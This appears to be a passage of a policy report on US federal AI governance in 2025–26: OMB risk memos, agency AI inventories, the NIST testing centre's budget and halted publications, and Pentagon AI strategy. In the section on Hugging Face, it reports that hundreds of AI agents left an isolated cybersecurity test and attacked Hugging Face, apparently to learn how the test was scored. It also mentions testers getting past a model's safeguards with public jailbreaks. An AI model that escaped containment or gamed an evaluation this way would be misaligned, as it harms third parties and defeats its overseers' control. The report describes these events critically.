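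Race framing became dominant in July. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025) reports that the White House compared the contest with the space race at the launch. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the plan's slogan, "Build, Baby, Build!", and reports that the White House directed departments to cut any red tape that might slow adoption. The plan also gives tasks to the US testing centre. But Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, note that it is not formally binding. The strongest race language is therefore in the text with the least legal force. The memo that binds agencies came out three months earlier, so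 the plan cannot have caused its wording, though the same beliefs may lie behind both.

The administration also added a requirement of its own. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to make sure that the AI models the government buys prioritize truthfulness and ideological neutrality, ExecutiveGov reported. In December OMB issued memo M-26-04, which tells agencies how to apply the order. The administration is evidently willing to impose some conditions on suppliers, but this one concerns a model's political slant, and a model could meet it and still make dangerous mistakes. Brookings doubts that anyone can build a truly neutral language model and urges OMB to apply the requirement evenly so that it does not just shift the bias from one side to the other.

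### The old memo and the new one

The Office of Management and Budget's earlier memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, told agencies to apply extra safeguards to AI that affected people's safety or rights. M-25-21 merged the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact" AI. Neither memo covers national security systems.

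| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance date | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| Testing before use | In conditions close to real use; no use if the results are poor | Required, with a plan to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Required; no use unless benefits clearly outweigh risks | Required; adds costs and a signature accepting the risk |
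| Independent review | A separate step | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Human oversight | Required, with a fail-safe where nobody can step in at once | Required, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeal to a person | Where practicable, for AI that affects rights | When appropriate, for all high-impact AI |
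| Discrimination | Measure gaps between groups; stop if unable to fix them | Assess unlawful discrimination; no separate test |
| Notice of a decision that went against someone | Required for AI that affects rights | Not among the required practices |
| Opting out | Required for AI that affects rights | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified |

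Both texts include the five practices that matter most here: testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and appeal. Both also require an agency that cannot comply to stop using the system. "Removing Barriers" therefore did not eliminate these rules. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, sees this continuity as a sign that guardrails have bipartisan support.

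The deadlines show the change of priority more clearly. In 2024, agencies had eight months to put the safeguards in place and a year to write a strategy for adopting AI. In 2025, OMB gave them a year for the safeguards and 180 days for the strategy. The shorter strategy deadline is partly reasonable, because agencies could reuse the strategies they had been preparing under the old memo. But they could also have reused their work on safeguards, and that deadline became longer. Agencies that had missed the original safeguards deadline were given a new one sixteen months after it.

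The exemption for pilots may matter more than any single deletion. M-24-10 treated pilots as the last stage of testing and encouraged agencies to run them with strong safeguards. Under M-25-21, an agency can skip the minimum practices for a pilot of "limited scale and duration" if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot, although the agency should still apply them where practicable. The exemption makes sense for a ten-person trial, but the memo sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so a large agency could run a pilot on thousands of people for a year and argue that it qualified.

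Urgency explains some of the changes better than others. Under M-24-10, agencies were to measure whether a system worked worse for some groups, consult underserved communities and put officials responsible for equity on their AI boards. These clauses conflicted with the Trump administration's wider campaign against diversity programmes, which would probably have removed them even without talk of an AI race. The pilot exemption and the loss of opt-outs are harder to attribute to that campaign. Both reduce the work an agency must do before launching a system, which was the aim of the replacement memo.

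### Who decides that a system is risky

Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The 2025 conditions for a waiver are almost word for word those of 2024, although the National Law Review lists allowing waivers among the main differences in the 2025 memos.

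An agency can avoid the safeguards more easily by deciding that a system is not high-impact. OMB relaxed the procedure for this decision in M-25-21, though it kept the strict procedure for waiving a safeguard. Each memo lists purposes for which an agency must presume that an AI use is risky. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could overrule the presumption, after a documented risk assessment of that particular system, and the agency had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" notifies the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer gives the document to OMB if OMB asks. The officer can still reverse the decision, and the agency must publish a summary.

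The decision depends largely on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for what the agency does. That phrase appears in both memos, although Brookings presents the test as new in 2025. The change seems to be in the presumption, because the 2025 list of risky purposes covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis. A decision can have several principal bases, so an official who reads "a principal basis" as "the principal basis" sets a higher bar than the memo does.

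In the hypothetical benefits office, a tool drafts decisions on disability claims, and a caseworker reads every draft before signing it. One official could conclude that the caseworker decides and the tool only helps, so the office would not need a test, an impact assessment or an appeal process. Another could reply that a tired caseworker approves nearly every draft, which makes the draft a principal basis for the decision. M-25-21 supports the second reading, because it allows a high-impact label whether or not a human oversees the decision, but it leaves the choice to the agency.

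Agencies have disagreed about which uses count as high-impact. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement excluded uses when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled its uses high-impact even while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Across the government, agencies placed 110 uses in a new category for systems presumed high-impact but found not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, thought that the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She has an interest in defending the older approach, but the disagreement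 between the two border agencies supports her point about confusion.

The duties of chief AI officers shifted in the same direction. In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget required them to run a risk management programme, assess risks where necessary and set up controls to keep non-compliant AI out of use. They also had to advocate the benefits of AI, so the conflict between promoting systems and policing them existed before the Trump administration. In 2025, the Office of Management and Budget called on them to "champion their agency's AI goals". They still oversee compliance and arrange independent reviews, but they no longer have to assess risks themselves or build controls.

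Agencies must also let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risk of an AI system, and OMB encourages them to choose people who answer for the results of the programme that will use it. Such officials know the work well but also have a strong reason to accept the risk. The memo's stated reason for delegating this power is "ensuring that swift action is possible with sufficient guardrails in place". In Collier's terms this comes close to a smoking gun, since an official text links speed to a change in who controls a safeguard. However, this evidence covers only that one change, which could improve or weaken safety. The official has to sign the assessment after seeing the independent reviewer's comments, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards.

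### How much AI agencies use

Agencies listed 710 uses of AI in 2023 and 3,611 in 2025, and the number of agencies reporting rose from 21 to 41. The Department of Health and Human Services had the most uses in 2025, with 447 (Government Executive, 2026). Across all agencies, 445 of the 2025 uses were high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had nearly half of these, 215, according to the Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations.

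These totals exaggerate the spread of AI in government. About 9% of the listed uses had already ended, and many others had not started. The Global Government Forum counts 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or were piloting. Brookings found that some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, sometimes more than once. But the list also leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and anything the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, deployed in other agencies.

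Reporting rules can greatly affect the number of AI uses an agency lists. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425 in one year after the agency began to include research and development, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much. Leaving NASA out of both years cuts the government's growth in 2025 from about 70% to about 50%. The growth rate is also uncertain because sources differ on the 2024 total. The Global Government Forum gives 1,757 uses, which would make the increase more than 100%, while the Brookings percentages imply about 2,130.

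High-impact uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the list fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Adding back the 110 uses that agencies presumed risky and then ruled out brings the share to 15.4%, so the relaxed procedure could account for most of the fall. But agencies might have ruled out many of the same systems under the old memo, which allowed this with more paperwork, or most new uses might have been harmless office tools. Among the uses that Brookings could trace from one year to the next, 32 lost the high-impact label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which sorted threats at FBI field offices. Eight others gained the label, including tools for medical billing and diagnosis.

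### The deadline of April 2026

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document the safeguards for every high-impact use of AI or end that use. OMB does not appear to have published how many agencies met the deadline. The best evidence is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies.

Two departments did well. The Labor Department reported full compliance for its only high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs, which had a much harder job because it had so many medical systems to document, filled in all the required fields for 90 deployed uses and withdrew or retired four others.

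Compliance varied among other agencies. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining uses. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet the requirements. The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, did not list risk levels. Another version of the FedScoop article counts NASA, the State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the General Services Administration among the agencies that met the requirements, which is hard to reconcile with these details.

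The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered nor posted an update. Justice and Homeland Security matter most because both use AI in law enforcement. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and search for a match in a biometric database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse, since everyone knew the date was coming. Agencies had been working towards similar requirements since March 2024.

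The total number of waivers is also unknown, but it seems to be tiny. FedScoop describes one in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, where the chief AI officer waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, although the department does not class that tool as high-impact. By contrast, agencies decided 110 times that a presumed risk was not a risk, which suggests that they prefer this easier route. Counting only waivers would understate how often agencies avoid the safeguards and make the rule look far stronger than it is.

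Agencies were also late with earlier paperwork. They had to publish plans to comply with the memo by 30 September 2025, but FedScoop could find only about 20 plans and 14 adoption strategies across 22 agencies. A general shortage of staff and time fits these gaps better than neglect of safety in particular, since agencies published fewer adoption strategies than compliance plans.

Missing records also make it hard to judge how much testing agencies do. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from the official data, shows that for any given safeguard, about seven in ten agencies state nothing. Some of those agencies have no high-impact systems to report on, and the register records only what agencies claim to have done. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more detail about its safeguards in 2024 than in its 2025 release. This is a small loss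 on the measure of freedom to publish, though the department added information again when the deadline arrived.

### What slows agencies down

For a study of AI adoption in government, Brookings interviewed current and former technologists at eight agencies and read the comments that companies and others had sent to the White House about regulations that hinder AI. The main obstacles in the study, which do not include safety rules, are a shortage of skilled people, a culture that punishes risk, slow purchasing and budgeting, old computer systems and public distrust.

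Permission from leaders mattered a great deal. Several technologists who had successfully expanded a pilot said a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Wirtschafter writes in TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* that without such support, even able staff fall back on conventional methods. White House directives helped under both Biden and Trump because staff could cite them when a cautious superior objected. Urgent language can help in this way without requiring anyone to skip a test.

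The government's own decisions partly caused the staff shortage. The Biden administration expected to hire about 250 AI specialists by the summer of 2024 and planned for 500 more the following year. Under Trump the government cut its workforce, and Brookings found only 160 full-time job listings since the start of 2025 that explicitly required AI expertise, compared with 318 listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024 alone. Brookings also suggests that staff may have become more hesitant about AI because DOGE openly linked it to job cuts. Frightening the staff who must carry out adoption can slow it and also weaken safety, because the specialists who can install a model are often the ones who can test it.

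Some of the obstacles are rules, but most of those rules are not about AI. The comments to the White House listed a security approval for cloud services, a second security assessment before an agency may turn on a system, the general purchasing regulations, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which an agency may wait six to nine months for approval to survey users about a tool. The two security checks protect people, so under a broad definition of safety they could count as safety rules that cause delay. They were designed for software that rarely changes, whereas an AI model may change several times a year.

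Few of these complaints are about the AI safeguards. This is unsurprising, because most deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information, and requirements that agencies had not carried out cannot have taken much of their time. The requirements might still have deterred agencies from starting AI projects. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, found that agencies and suppliers had trouble fitting AI guidance into existing purchasing rules and often could not tell when in the purchasing process to assess risk. Clearer instructions would remove the resulting delay while keeping the assessment.

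Barbaccia was therefore right to blame procurement. There is good evidence that bureaucracy slows agencies, but little evidence that AI safety rules do. An administration whose main goal was faster adoption would have gained more from keeping its specialists and reducing paperwork than from dropping opt-outs.

### The offices that check agencies

Inspectors general, who audit departments from within, and departments' own civil-rights offices help check that agencies follow AI rules. M-24-10 suggested that agencies include their inspector general's office on their AI boards. Current Office of Management and Budget instructions omit that suggestion but still require the boards to include officials for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

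Larger changes came from outside the AI memos. On 24 January 2025, the day after he signed the order on removing barriers, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, citing changing priorities. In March, Homeland Security moved to eliminate most of the jobs in its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, saying that such offices obstructed immigration enforcement. Neither stated reason concerned AI, although the timing is consistent with displacement. The dismissals covered departments with very different amounts of AI, and they look like part of a wider effort to bring the executive branch under presidential control. Both actions can still weaken AI oversight. At Homeland Security, which runs Mobile Fortify, a clause that gives civil-rights officials a seat on an AI board has little effect if few such officials remain.

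The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, is better protected. It does not answer to the president, and OMB's AI memos do not apply to it. It has kept publishing unwelcome findings while departments were under orders to hurry. A GAO report that Brookings cites criticised OMB's guidance for not fully addressing privacy, including the handling of sensitive data. GAO recommended that OMB identify known privacy risks and share ways to audit models for them, but it can't force OMB to comply.

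### The attempt to override state laws

OMB's memos bind federal agencies, but companies remain subject to state law. In trying to limit those state laws, the administration has framed AI as a race much more openly than it did with its own departments. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill. A few weeks later, the action plan proposed steering federal money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*. The plan also recognized states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not specify who would decide which laws were prudent and which were burdensome.

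In December 2025 Trump went further with an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered onerous and attach conditions to some broadband funding. Although an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the threat of lawsuits and lost grants may be enough to make legislators weaken a bill before they vote on it.

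States continued to legislate. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The law is lighter than SB 1047, which would have required safety testing before release, and California adopted it while the White House was calling for a race and threatening to withhold funds. The federal drive of 2025 cannot explain the retreat from mandatory testing, because the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before Trump returned to office, but race framing may have helped make SB 53 milder.

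## The United States testing centre: three names, one budget

While the White House tried to hold back state laws on AI companies, a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, kept testing those companies' models. The Biden administration founded the office in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence" the month before. Its regular budget was $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026.

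### What the centre is for

Lutnick presented the 2025 renaming as a break with the past. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The AI Safety Institute had no power to limit anyone, since companies gave it their models voluntarily. The task list published with his remarks keeps much of the old work and adds tasks of a different kind. The left-hand column below draws on the 2023 and 2024 mission statements quoted in Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025).

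| | AI Safety Institute (2023–24) | CAISI (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Research, guidance and model evaluations to find and reduce safety risks | Industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Risks | "AI safety risks" and known impacts | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Safety, security, testing, and labelling of AI-generated content | Security, plus voluntary standards developed with industry |
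| Foreign AI | No mention | Assess rivals' models, hidden backdoors and the state of competition |
| Foreign rules | No mention | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of US technology |

The remit now covers a narrower range of harms. The word "demonstrable" gives the centre little basis for studying a danger that nobody has yet seen, such as an AI system escaping its makers' control, though the events of summer 2026 made that danger easier to demonstrate. The remit also includes more work on rivals. One new task, arguing abroad against restraints on American models, gives the centre a reason to play down test results that support such restraints.

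The centre's tasks barely changed with its third name. The list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is the 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few references to a NIST laboratory reworded. Neither list includes the word "safety". Some supporters of the centre were not much troubled by the omission. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, welcomed the 2025 change as the same core mission under a new name. Brookings had already called "safety institute" a misnomer, since policymakers also want AI to be reliable, secure and fair.

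The centre's five focus areas, which NIST (2026) listed in a March 2026 presentation, are a better sign of the change in priorities. The first was to support "the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". The others were to help American AI spread abroad, track competition with China, support secure deployment and protect American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment is close to the centre's 2024 mission. Promoting adoption had therefore become one of the testing centre's stated duties, although a slide is weak evidence of how its staff spent their time.

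### Ten million dollars

The $10 million for fiscal 2026 was the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At 3% inflation, that sum would buy about 6% less in 2026 than in 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Britain's AISI has six to eight times as much, depending on whether one counts the loan.

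The centre's workload grew while its regular budget stayed at $10 million. In 2024 two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to let it test their models. By May 2026 five had, so the regular budget per company fell from $5 million to $2 million, or to $3 million with the loan. This measure is crude because one company may release many more models than another. It also leaves out the Chinese models that the centre assesses and its agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. Congress was already providing $10 million under Biden, so the adoption drive is at most to blame for the failure to raise the budget.

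Both parties in Congress want to raise the centre's budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026. The bill would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it, though Congress would still have to approve the money separately. Obernolte thinks the need is "closer to $100 million a year". FedScoop reports that he proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact amount. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the larger sum.

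Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let the centre do roughly its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill would not give the centre power over companies. A more ambitious draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors, whom frontier developers would have to hire. Developers could still ignore the auditors' advice. The government had slightly more legal power under Biden, whose 2023 order used a defence production law to make companies share test results with it. That mandate lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order.

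### Two directors and a deleted page

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's new director. The White House forced him out four days later. His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to the Financial Express. Arvind Raman then became acting director while continuing to head NIST, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

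Fall's short term began with an apparent expansion of testing. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would let the centre test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from prioritising rapid innovation. The department had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

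The announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week. Reuters reported the removal in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) but could get no explanation. A later Wall Street Journal report, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed sources who said White House officials had told the centre to take the page down while they finished an executive order on advanced AI. Nobody has reported that the agreements themselves lapsed.

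There is no good public count of the centre's staff. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff, but that the American centre has some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The Associated Press mentions departures in 2026 without giving a number, and the loss of evaluators is not as well documented as the loss of leaders.

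### When the centre stopped publishing

In 2024 the centre published results on American models. That November it reported on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had tested before release for biological, cyber and software abilities. Its researchers got past the model's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. A month later the centre published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1. The 2025 and 2026 assessments that NIST and Senator Ted Budd cite are all of Chinese models.

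The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to halt its public assessments, so the instruction dates from early June at the latest. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but Senator Budd's office (2026) had already sent the White House a letter about the halt on 26 June.

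The ban was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that its developer, Z.ai, lets anyone download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable such model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of an American model four months older. In late November this was still the latest assessment on the centre's page. The centre also published other material, including guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training, and NIST announced a joint exercise with AISI. The public missed out on test results, above all those for American models.

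Officials said the halt would last while they implemented the new executive order. In the order, Trump gave departments 60 days from 2 June to set up the new testing process, so that reason should have expired on 1 August. More than three months after that date, the centre had published no further assessments. In November, Cairncross's office also declined to hand over key documents on the testing process, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit that had sued to obtain them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

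### A classified process led by other agencies

Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) moved much of the authority over testing to security agencies. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified method for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies must consult Commerce, through the head of NIST, when they design the process, but the NSA does not have to consult Commerce about a particular model. The order does not name the testing centre.

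Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and Trump explicitly ruled out reading the order as a basis for compulsory licensing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry wanted to cut this to 14.

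That reduction is a specific case of pressure for speed shortening pre-deployment testing, though it is measured against a draft. No federal framework of this kind existed before June, so 30 voluntary days are more than developers had previously offered under any of Trump's presidential orders.

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had himself invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that centre staff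 had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which suggests a looser arrangement than the October plan.

Critics of the move fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being near the president. Both could happen, but more influence inside government would not make up for losing the right to publish. When results are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have followed, ignored or changed them.

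### The restriction on Anthropic's models

A June 2026 decision showed how little influence the centre's work could have. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounts that the Commerce Department limited access to two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens, and that Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5 altogether. The Financial Express describes the measure as a temporary export restriction that followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

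The testing centre is part of the department that made this decision, and it seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to reopen access. The centre also played only a minor part when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

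The administration took an American company's best models away from foreign customers, at a cost to that company, while Chinese developers were offering a free alternative. This counts against the idea that it always put rapid deployment first. It also shows that a government can act on fears about AI without making much use of the people it employs to measure the danger.

### Hugging Face, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

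In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for developers. The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

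The disclosure gave the centre's defenders an example they had lacked. At a House hearing the next day, Obernolte, a Republican who also wants American AI to lead, used danger framing when he said that it "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". Kratsios agreed at the same hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". The White House had been growing more worried since spring, when Anthropic's earlier Mythos model showed how well AI could exploit software, and the Hugging Face disclosure added to that concern. The debate changed quickly, but the centre's budget was still $10 million in November.

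As more reports of AI agents escaping control appeared, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Trump dismissed the warnings, sometimes calling them a "hoax", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). But two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

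Under the accord, the companies promise to work with independent auditors, who will check whether systems behave as their designers intended. They also promise to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems. The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Private auditors may be a useful addition, but the published terms give the government's own testers no obvious role in checking the results.

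On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its stated task is to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it and reports to Trump and Wiles. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President Vance and Bessent to the list, and none of those named works for the Commerce Department.

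### The work that went on

Several facts suggest that the government was not dismantling the centre. The Wall Street Journal in June and Transformer in July reported that the centre was still evaluating models after the June halt. In May it had agreements with more companies than ever. Transformer judged that the centre "isn't under threat" but had been sidelined.

The AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" on its cover, also gave the centre work. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quote the plan's instruction that NIST, including the centre, help prepare standards for responding when AI systems fail. The centre used NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page to seek experts who could help deliver the plan through federal jobs, guest research posts and nonprofit partnerships. This recruitment suggests that officials did not intend to close the centre.

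It is less clear how much the continued testing achieves. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but do not credit the American centre with any. The American testers may have found faults that the companies kept confidential, but outsiders cannot check without published assessments.

### Four possible causes

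Hostility to Anthropic is a good explanation for Burns's removal. Transformer and the Wall Street Journal both report that officials saw a connection, and he had been in the job only four days, too short a time to have failed at it. The hostility may also have contributed to the June restriction. But it cannot explain why the White House deleted a page about Google, Microsoft and xAI, or why the centre stopped publishing on any American company. It also had limits, since Anthropic kept its testing agreement and joined the September accord.

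Rivalry between departments fits more of the events. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and that some officials were upset because the order assigned a new group work the centre already did. The deleted page, the halt and the plan to move officials all shifted control from Commerce to the White House and the security agencies. Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people with a side in the dispute. There is also a good reason for some of the secrecy, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers. That reason applies less to GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and test, and the centre did publish its assessment of that model.

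Low pay probably limits how much the centre can test, whoever is president, but it does not affect whether the centre may publish what it finds. Kratsios told Congress that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants an organisation that can attract them for limited "tours of duty". If each evaluator cost $250,000 a year, an invented figure that is modest by the industry's standards, the whole $10 million would pay for 40 people and no computing.

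Race framing best explains the new remit, because the tasks added in 2025 concern adversaries, competition and American dominance of standards. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* site uses the same language, opening with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". Race framing explains the halt less well. Sacks made the usual case for speed when he warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, but the June order was a victory for Cairncross and Bessent, who wanted more emphasis on security. The centre lost its freedom to publish when the government became more afraid of AI, well over a year after the adoption drive began.

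Supporters of the centre also used the race argument. In his June letter Budd, a Republican, wrote of the "fight to maintain American leadership in AI" and asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that open findings help American developers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks later, though there is no evidence that his letter prompted it.

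## The United States military: speed as doctrine

OMB's risk rules for civilian agencies do not cover national security systems. A few statutes and the Defense Department's own policies set the limits for most military AI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new six-page AI strategy to the whole department, in which he treated slowness as the greater danger (Department of War, 2026). The Trump administration has called the Defense Department the Department of War since September 2025.

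### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth relies on race framing throughout. He calls military AI "a race" and later an "AI arms race", names no rival, and claims that the United States already leads. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, prefers catch-up framing. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that he has stressed that the department has long under-used AI and must now spread it quickly through the whole workforce. Both men urge speed, and both could be right, since a military can be ahead of its rivals and still use less AI than it could.

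Hegseth ranks slowness above "imperfect alignment" as a risk in the sentence that Arbel and Tokson quote, which appears under the heading "Speed Wins", but he estimates neither risk. Immediately afterwards, he orders monthly figures on how fast the department's seven flagship projects deploy their systems. He also wants later funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. He does not require any of these figures to include errors, so a tool that arrives early and makes more mistakes could score better than a slower, more reliable one until a mistake spoils a mission.

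The seven flagship projects differ greatly in how much harm a mistake could do. One gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. All seven projects had six months to give their first demonstration.

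Hegseth also told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. The department must be able to move that fast, though it doesn't have to deploy every model within a month. But he set the same target for a chatbot that drafts emails and a model that helps plan strikes.

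### The argument that delay costs lives

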